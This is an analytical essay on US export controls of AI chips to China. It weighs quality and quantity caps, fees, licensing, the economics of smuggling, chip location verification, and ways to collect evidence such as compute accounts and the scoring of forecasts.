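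A limit tied to China's best chip also has to specify what happens when that chip gets worse. Huawei's 910C has about 76% of the processing power of Nvidia's H200, and the newer 950, which has smaller processors, has about half. If Huawei runs out of foreign memory and stops making the 910C, the permitted performance would fall by about a third, so Nvidia would have to withdraw a chip it had been allowed to sell.

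The matching rule limits only the quality of chips, even if the match is measured perfectly. Displacement was so low in 2026 that nearly every permitted chip would have added to China's computing power. Moolenaar therefore pairs the rule with a limit on quantity, as do Phillips-Robins and Tan.

Moolenaar expects the rule to let American companies dominate the Chinese market, which seems unlikely while Beijing decides what Chinese companies may import. Chinese officials would have less reason to let in a chip that only matches Huawei's than they had to let in the H200, and they turned down most of the H200s. The rule also does little for an official worried mainly about the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware points out that an army can use excellent chips made in small numbers, which a standard based on volume production does not count.

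### Counting chips

Moolenaar's second condition was that China's total computing power should stay below 10% of America's. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that America now has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China. They suggest a target of 8 or 9 times, which would leave room for some chip sales.

A ratio is the limit closest to what officials care about, but it is the hardest to apply. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States had roughly 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Moolenaar's 10 percent cap would have been about 1.44 million. Whether China was under it depends on which chips officials count and how many were smuggled, which Epoch AI estimates only as a range.

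| What officials count | China's total (millions) | US lead | Room under the cap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies own | 1.0 | 14 | 0.44 |
| Owned, plus low smuggling estimate | 1.29 | 11 | 0.15 |
| Owned, plus median smuggling estimate | 1.66 | 8.7 | None, over by 0.22 |
| Owned, plus high smuggling estimate | 2.6 | 5.5 | None, over by 1.16 |
| Owned, median smuggled and rented | 2.69 | 5.4 | None, over by 1.25 |

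BIS could cite the same cap to approve another 440,000 H100-equivalents or to stop all sales. Moolenaar defined the total as China's own production plus chips sold into China, which is close to the most permissive row. The August letter would also let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies up to the same performance threshold, but it does not say that rented chips count towards the 10%.

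A yearly estimate makes such errors worse, as Phillips-Robins and Tan argue, because BIS would approve or block a whole year's orders based on one number. They also doubt that spy agencies are suited to this kind of commercial research. If officials cannot avoid error, they can choose its direction by setting a stricter ratio if they most fear arming a rival, or a looser one if they most fear hurting American firms. That is sound advice, but in following it officials would again face the disagreement over purposes that the ratio was supposed to settle.

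Chips that counted their own calculations would make a total easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this technology as still needing research. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years, so officials could not rely on the technology before the early 2030s.

An absolute cap needs less information. The Diffusion Rule gave countries allocations and required exporters to state the total TPP in each licence application, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS could have tracked each country's total by adding up the applications. That works for a country that imports its chips legally, but in China it would miss Huawei's output and smuggled chips.

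BIS's January 2026 cap limits China's purchases of a chip model to half of that model's American sales. This is even easier to check, because sellers know their own shipments, but it doesn't account for the computing power China already has. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1. If American buyers add 10 and China buys 5, the United States goes from having 10 times as much as China to 3.3 times as much, even if Chinese factories make nothing. The real fall would be much smaller because BIS has applied the cap only to H200-class chips, but the example shows why Phillips-Robins and Tan want a lower fraction before officials extend the cap to stronger chips.

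Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act of 2025 would have limited exports without setting a fixed number, by giving American companies first claim on AI chips before sellers could export them to China. Nvidia led a successful campaign against it. Such a rule would allow almost no exports during a shortage and plenty during a glut, when American chipmakers would most need the sales. Officials would only have to verify that no American buyer was waiting, though sellers could dispute what counts as a serious order.

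### Fees and licences

A fee lets buyers decide how many chips are worth the extra cost. To set it well, officials need to know the harm from each sale and how easily China can switch suppliers, the two quantities in Alekseev and Lin's formula. The 25% tariff on H200s was probably too small to change many orders, because Chinese companies were paying triple the earlier price on the unofficial market.

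Case-by-case licensing lets officials use information that no formula could include, such as a rumour about a buyer's owners. BIS chose this approach again for the remote access rule of November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). But outsiders cannot see officials' mistakes. The public learned which Chinese companies BIS had approved for H200-class chips only because a House committee released the records six months later.

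Mast's version of the Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days' notice of each licence. BIS would have to certify that the sale would not harm America's advantage in "total nationally-installed processing power". The bill sets no ratio for that advantage, so an official who wanted to approve a sale could nearly always certify it. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, so stopping a sale the president wanted would usually take two thirds of both houses.

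### The price gap

Trade economists warn that the tighter a limit is, the more it pays to evade it. Scarcity raises the price in the restricted country, and the gap between that price and the price elsewhere is the smuggler's reward. For each server, the expected profit is

(1 − π)S − C − T − πF

where S is the price in China, C the price abroad, T the cost of false papers and transport, π the chance that the authorities seize the server, and F the fine.

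Suppose a server costs $300,000 abroad and $50,000 to smuggle into China. If it sells there for $900,000, the price in October 2026, a smuggler who faces a 25% chance of seizure and no fine can expect to make $325,000. If it sells for $500,000, the expected profit is only $25,000. To make smuggling unprofitable, the authorities would have to seize 61% of servers at the higher price and 30% at the lower one. A fine of $900,000 per seized server would cut those shares to 31% and 11%.

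Allowing legal sales with a fee shrinks the price gap. If anyone in China could buy the same server legally for $300,000 plus 25%, nobody would pay a smuggler more than $375,000, and a 7% chance of seizure would be enough to end the smuggling. But Washington cannot close the gap alone. The legal route it opened for H200s did not lower their unofficial price, because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

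The argument also doesn't prove that limits are futile, because smugglers replace only some of the missing chips. In the Institute for Progress's main estimate for the B30A, a ban still removed three quarters of what China would have bought.

### Location checks

Supporters of tight limits reply that the government could raise π. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that technology for checking a chip's location could cut smuggling to "negligible levels", if the government had the will to use it.

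Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method of checking where a chip is. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with an identity that the server can authenticate. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

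A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but can't speed it up, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server checking it, unless someone has copied its secret key to another machine. A slow reply may only mean a poor connection, and a chip that never replies could be in Shenzhen or unplugged in a warehouse. Someone therefore still has to inspect chips that reply slowly or not at all.

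IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank proposal, estimated that a software-only version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is more cautious. It recommends these checks together with physical inspections, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and expects them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. One difficulty is that chips change hands, so CSET wants a single body to track where each one should be.

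Nvidia's position on chip tracking has changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its location software, Eastland reports.

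The Chip Security Act, also in the defence package, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) reads the March text as letting periodic audits satisfy the requirement without any electronic check, and as giving Commerce up to a year to act. An operator who knows the date of an audit can bring in borrowed chips or hide the paperwork, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced.

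If checks cut smuggling, the price of chips in China will rise, and so will the reward for smugglers who still get through. Checks also don't stop renting, because a Chinese company can use a chip that stays where its licence says it should be. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will find a way around any single point of control, and proposes three layers covering training runs, access to models and cloud customers. Layers help when a buyer has to pass through all of them, but buying, smuggling and renting are alternatives, so a buyer needs only one that is open.

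### Mistakes that last

Officials cannot take back chips that have already been delivered. The Overwatch Act would cancel existing licences, but delivered chips would stay in China and work for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on chips that arrived before the 2023 rule. Location checks would not let Washington switch chips off either. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill of that name, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch".

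Restriction can also do permanent damage. Chinese factories that open because Nvidia was absent will not close when it returns, and their engineers will keep what they learned. Sanders and Rasser both expect China to build its own industry eventually whatever Washington does, and The Cipher Brief quotes Rasser as saying that permanent Chinese dependence "isn't realistic". If they are right, restriction only makes that industry arrive sooner, so the lasting damage is much smaller than if restriction had created the whole industry.

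The harm from a mistaken sale fades over time, while the harm from China's domestic industry starting early grows, as in the five-year example. The chips that BIS approved by May equal about 4% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will equal about 0.6% of output in 2028. China would still keep whatever it trained or discovered with the chips in the meantime.

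Waiting and selling for now both have effects that cannot be undone, so the common advice to put off irreversible steps does not settle the choice. Waiting means refusing licences while Chinese chipmakers take the orders, and selling means delivering chips that will outlast the policy. Which option does less harm over a year depends mostly on whether Chinese chipmakers could fill the extra orders, and in 2026 the memory shortage mostly prevented that.

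Frequent changes also do harm. Chatham House says that Washington's reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries. Moolenaar's ratio would make reversals automatic, because sales would stop whenever the American lead fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it recovered. Chinese companies that lost the H20 overnight would be unlikely to come to depend on such an unstable supply.

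Congress seems about to choose to wait. Under Mast's text, BIS would have to refuse every licence for advanced AI chips until two weeks after the administration delivers its AI strategy. The strategy must assess whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips, but the text sets no deadline for that assessment.

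## Collect the evidence that would narrow the disagreement

Officials could not do the assessment in Mast's bill well today, because nobody has collected the figures it requires. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a written debate staged by CSIS, Macchiavelli argues that controls cost American firms sales and may push China to innovate faster, but admits that there is "little to no empirical evidence" of how large that push is. CSIS researchers Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman accept both drawbacks, but reply that China was seeking self-sufficiency anyway, so what matters is how fast it would have advanced without controls. They want the government to measure the effects in close to real time.

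| Quantity | Supporters of tight limits expect | Supporters of sales expect | Observation that would separate them | Who holds the data | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Huawei sells all it makes, so imports add to the total | Imports replace Huawei's chips | Size of China's 2026 chip market; Huawei's unsold stock after a large delivery | Market research firms, Huawei | Early 2027 |
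| Induced innovation | Beijing invests the same whatever Washington does | Investment rises when limits tighten | Chinese orders for chipmaking machines after a change in either direction | Toolmakers, Chinese chipmakers | 2027 for orders, 2028 for output |
| Rented computing power | Renting undoes much of the limit until BIS closes it off | Customers move elsewhere when BIS acts | Sales to Chinese-owned customers, before and after the November rule | Cloud companies, BIS | Mid-February 2027 |
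| Effect on capability | Models trained only on Chinese chips fall further behind | Better methods make up the shortage | Lag of a leading model trained only on Chinese chips | Developers, CAISI | 2027, if DeepSeek keeps to its plan |
| Adoption abroad | Buyers without American chips go without | They buy from Huawei | Bids and winners in foreign tenders | Foreign governments and data centres | 2027, if Huawei has chips to spare |

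The innovation row may be the hardest to fill. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing already expects Washington to cut off its chips at any time, so it will subsidise its chipmakers during a pause as well as a ban. If so, Chinese orders for chipmaking machines should follow the same path whether the limit is tightened or loosened. A rise in orders after one tightening would prove little, because buyers also stockpile when they fear the next rule.

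Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, which implies that limits on hardware will do little to hold back capability. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts America's stock at 14.3 million AI chips and China's at 4.6 million, but argues that China needs only enough in one place for one laboratory to keep up. This suggests that the number of chips one Chinese laboratory can use in one place is a more precise test than national totals, and outsiders can partly check it. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

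### Publish deliveries as well as licences

BIS must normally keep licence applications confidential, but it gives them to Congress when the chair or ranking member of a suitable committee asks, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the House committee could publish the H200 records only after determining that withholding them was against the national interest.

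A 2025 law requires BIS to report to two committees, starting in August 2026. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), the requirement covers only recipients that are in an arms-embargoed country and also on the Entity List or a list of military end users. The Pentagon's list of military companies, which includes Tencent, does not count as one of these lists.

Licence figures can mislead even when they are complete. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS and export lawyers attribute BIS's high approval rate for blacklisted Chinese companies partly to the fact that most companies don't apply if they expect a refusal. The H200 requests may overstate demand, since a company that expects BIS to cut its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. BIS approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba, and everything requested for Tencent, Baidu and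 BYD, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

Business Today notes that only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three companies in February, then withdrew them and did not relist them until June. Companies on the list at the time of approval therefore received 17% of the approved chips, rather than the 31% that McGuire called astonishing.

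Washington already has better information about deliveries, because customs officials can count the licensed H200s that pass through the United States for testing. The 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would come to about $600 million if the customs value matched the price. Quarterly totals without buyers' names would add little to what Nvidia already reports, and they would not cover the final stage of delivery, where CNA found 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Licences could require exporters to report that stage.

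### Stagger the licences

BIS could learn more from its licences by randomly choosing which vetted buyers receive chips now and which wait six months, then comparing how many Huawei chips each group buys. The 2026 approvals don't allow this comparison because BIS didn't choose the companies at random and few chips arrived.

Even a fair draw could give the wrong answer. For example, the early group might receive 100,000 H200s and buy 30,000 fewer Huawei chips, while the waiting group, which could not get enough Huawei chips before, buys those 30,000. The groups' purchases would then differ by 60,000, suggesting that each H200 displaced 0.6 Huawei chips. The true figure would be zero, because Huawei's total sales would not have changed. Researchers would therefore have to track Huawei's total sales and unsold stock as well as the two groups' purchases.

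The size of China's market in 2026 may give a rough answer sooner. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that the market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% and that Chinese suppliers would take about half of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. After the H200s failed to arrive, TrendForce raised the Chinese share to nearly 90%. If we set the 2025 market at 100 and treat all other sales as foreign, the original forecast was about 80 for Chinese suppliers and 80 for foreign ones.

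| Actual 2026 market | Chinese sales at 90% | Foreign sales lost | Chinese sales gained | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 144 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 120 | 108 | 68 | 28 | 0.4 |
| 89 | 80 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

TrendForce should know the total early in 2027. The result will be an upper estimate if Chinese chips would have sold better than forecast anyway, which is possible because DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's hardware.

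### Keep accounts of computing power

Tom Hwang, an economist at Canada's Privy Council Office, has proposed "compute accounts" modelled on national accounts, the tables from which governments calculate GDP. National accounts record what an economy produces and also who uses it, so a gap between the two reveals an error. For AI chips in one country, the supply side would be

stock at year's end = stock at the start + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips − exports − scrapped chips

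Statisticians would compare the result with the chips they could find in data centres and warehouses. Hwang earlier helped build a data hub on trade between Canada's provinces, which required combining figures from many sources and persuading officials to use them. He also wants input-output tables, which trace how a shortage in one industry spreads to its customers.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubts that the data exist. Analysts know little about which Chinese companies rent which chips from whom, how many chips smugglers move, or how readily buyers switch from one chip to another. They now know more about sales, but still little about the buyers.

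Parts of the accounts exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates chip sales from company reports, and Epoch AI has separate datasets on chip ownership and imports. Its researcher Daniel Carey has used input-output tables to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. ChinaTalk has tried to fill in both sides of the account for China, but its estimate of use depends on a guess that 20% of chips are busy. A survey of data-centre operators could replace that guess.

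The largest gap in the evidence is how much computing power Chinese companies rent. King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. The November rule will produce some of the missing records. BIS expects exporters to keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use.

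A provider that stops serving Chinese customers before the February deadline will never file an application, so the first figures will understate what China rented in 2026. BIS could ask every provider for last year's total. Researchers can use the rule's comment period to request this and to ask BIS to publish national totals.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the government could introduce all of these in about a year. The checks would help with legal chips. For smuggled chips, the main unknown is still the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to assume.

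Investigators could replace that assumption with a measurement by tracing serial numbers. If they traced 200 servers on sale in China and 50 came from schemes that prosecutors already knew about, the detection rate would be about 25%. The sample would have to be representative, since servers from the largest schemes may be the easiest to find.

### Count memory stacks and foreign tenders

Analysts can also limit the guesswork about China's own output by counting its scarcest part. A factory can't finish more AI chips than its memory allows:

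chips ≤ (Chinese HBM stacks + stockpiled stacks + smuggled stacks) ÷ stacks per chip

If Huawei had 2.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory and used eight on each chip, it could make at most 300,000 chips. Processor production sets a much looser limit. SemiAnalysis calculated that millions of Ascend processors would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's advanced lines could handle an estimated 45,000 by the end of 2025. Memory makers and their equipment suppliers know roughly how many stacks China produces, and teardowns show which ones Huawei uses.

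The limit no longer holds if the manufacturer switches to another kind of memory. Epoch AI expects half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be 950PRs, which don't use HBM, so analysts have to count their memory separately. Errors in counting smuggled HBM stacks matter less. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

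Researchers could use foreign tenders to test David Sacks's prediction, summarised by CSIS, that countries will turn to China if the United States won't sell to them. They could record each bidder's name, price and delivery date, then compare the five countries that came under licence requirements in November with similar countries that did not.

Two things would distort the comparison. BIS chose the five because it suspected diversion, so purchases there may fall simply because smugglers stop buying. And a tender without a Huawei bid doesn't show what the buyer would have preferred, so officials should also record whether they invited Huawei and, if so, why it declined. The sample should exclude American-owned data centres, which are largely exempt.

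### Score the forecasts

Experts have made many predictions about chip controls, and anyone can score the ones that include probabilities. The usual method, the Brier score, takes the probability the forecaster gave each possible answer, subtracts 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it was not, squares the result, and adds up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

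The RAND Forecasting Initiative combines many people's probability estimates on policy questions. Three of its closed questions concern export controls or chip trade, including *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* and one on how many companies would come under new controls.

| Question | Chance the crowd gave to what happened | Crowd's score | Score for giving every answer equal odds |
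|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chip exports to China (opened 2021, five ranges) | 11% | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| New AI export controls in 2025 (yes or no) | 95% | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Number of companies newly restricted (three answers) | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The crowd did well on two questions about policy but worse than blind guessing on the one about trade, where exports exceeded the top of the range it thought likely. Three questions are too few to rank forecasters. The scores also use the last forecast before each question closed, when forecasters may already have known part of the answer.

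Grunewald's forecast for 2026 is more useful, because it breaks down China's new computing power by source. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legal H200s, 25% Huawei chips, and the rest smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* gives a price of $27,000 per H200. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family sales in the autumn would amount to at most about 89,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter were below 1% of data-centre revenue, which would add at most about 40,000. For Huawei, the best available estimate is Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents, though it is a projection. The results come in two versions because analysts count a B300 as either 2.5 or 3.8 H100s.

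| Source | Forecast (B300s) | Evidence, B300 = 2.5 H100s | Evidence, B300 = 3.8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 192,000 | 36,000 | 23,000 |
| Huawei chips | 80,000 | 350,000 | 230,000 |
| Smuggled, or made abroad | 48,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 320,000 | 390,000 plus the unknown | 250,000 plus the unknown |

The total is probably within Grunewald's range, but scoring only that figure would miss two errors in his forecast. He expected five to eight times as many H200s as the autumn sales suggest, and Huawei made three to four times as much computing power as he expected. He may have underestimated Huawei partly because he thought a shortage of HBM would hold back Chinese output, and the 950PR avoids HBM.

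Washington had little to do with the H200 shortfall. BIS approved about 880,000 chips, more than the 480,000 to 730,000 H200s that the forecast implies, but Beijing then kept most of them out. Forecasters should therefore estimate the odds of each government's approval separately. If BIS is 90% likely to approve 500,000 chips and Beijing is 40% likely to admit them, the chance that they arrive is 36%. The year isn't over, and if Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong this month, H200s would exceed the forecast on the first conversion and roughly match it on the second.

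Grunewald also left out rented chips, because China does not own them. He noted that one cluster ByteDance rents in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents, nearly as many as he expected China to acquire in total.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score because the condition may never come true. McGuire predicted that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and the Institute for Progress forecast how far B30A sales would cut America's lead. Washington allowed neither the 3 million H200s nor the B30A sales, but researchers can still score the parts that do not depend on sales, such as whether Chinese factories make the equivalent of 3 million H100s in a year before 2028.

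Forecasters also need to name the dataset their forecasts will be scored against. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will keep about 15% of the world's computing power through 2027. Epoch AI's customs data already put China's share at about 10%, so the same forecast could be right according to one dataset and wrong according to another.

### Survey the experts

Surveys show how far experts disagree, but few include questions whose answers can later be checked. The Clark Center's *Chip War* polled leading American economists after Beijing began restricting Nvidia's chips in 2025 and weighted their answers by confidence. 57% were uncertain whether controls would contribute substantially to keeping American dominance in chips over ten years, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed. But 63% agreed that controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry,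 while 33% were uncertain and 4% disagreed.

The economists' comments in the Clark Center's full results show why the 63% is hard to interpret. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale thinks China may come to dominate the industry "DESPITE the export controls, not because of them", and says her research convinced her that past controls slowed China. Anil Kashyap of Chicago expects China to gain anyway, so he finds it hard to credit American policy. If China's share doubles by 2035, economists on both sides could say they were right. A better question would ask for China's market share under each of two specified policies, so that one of the two answers could later be checked.

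### What knowing the truth is worth

A simple calculation shows how much evidence is worth to an official who has to decide now. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that selling chips gains the United States 10 if displacement is strong and costs it 20 if displacement is weak. Restricting yields 0 either way. If p is the chance of strong displacement, selling yields on average

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

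so selling is right only if p is above two thirds. At even odds, selling loses 5 on average, and the official restricts and gets 0. An official who could learn the truth first would sell in the good case and restrict in the bad one, for an average of 5. At even odds, then, the truth is worth 5.

Real studies are less reliable. If a study is right 80% of the time, a finding of strong displacement raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, and selling then yields 4. The study will find strong displacement half the time, so it is worth 2. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because even a finding of strong displacement leaves p below two thirds and the official restricts anyway. This is a reason to fund one good count of deliveries instead of several more studies of patents.

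Learning the truth would be worth most, 6.7, to someone at the two-thirds threshold. It would be worth only 1 to someone 95% sure of strong displacement and 0.5 to someone 95% sure of the opposite, so committed people on both sides have little reason to press for better data.

An official could also sell a tenth of the chips as a trial. At even odds, the trial loses 0.5 on average. If it showed which case is true, the official could sell the other nine tenths in the good case, which is worth 4.5 on average, for a net gain of 4. But a trial that is too small reveals nothing. A tenth of the approved chips is about 88,000, close to the number that Nvidia's autumn sales imply, and analysts have learned little about displacement from those deliveries because Huawei could sell everything it made.

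### What no data would settle

Even perfect data would leave some disagreement, because Macchiavelli and the CSIS researchers disagree about what the controls are for. Macchiavelli wants to keep the economic benefits of trade with China while protecting American intellectual property, and sees lost sales as lost leverage. Girishankar and Borman want to keep dual-use technology from a military rival, and care more about keeping American firms ahead of their competitors than about how much those firms sell. If both sides learned that displacement was exactly 0.4, they could still recommend different limits.

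The other obstacle is uncertainty about when very powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic argues that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of competition with China. Learning in 2028 how many new factories the controls had prompted would be too late for someone who expects the decisive period to end before then. ICLE reports that Dylan Patel thinks the restrictions will lead China to win in the long run unless AI has a large effect in the short run. Better figures on Huawei's output could test his long-run prediction, but they wouldn't show when AI will have large effects.

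Agreement among experts would not supply the date either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation means variance, complete agreement would narrow the combined range by only about 30%. CFR surveyed 350 foreign policy experts on who would hold the most advanced AI by 2035, and they disagreed on almost everything except that governments were unprepared for it.
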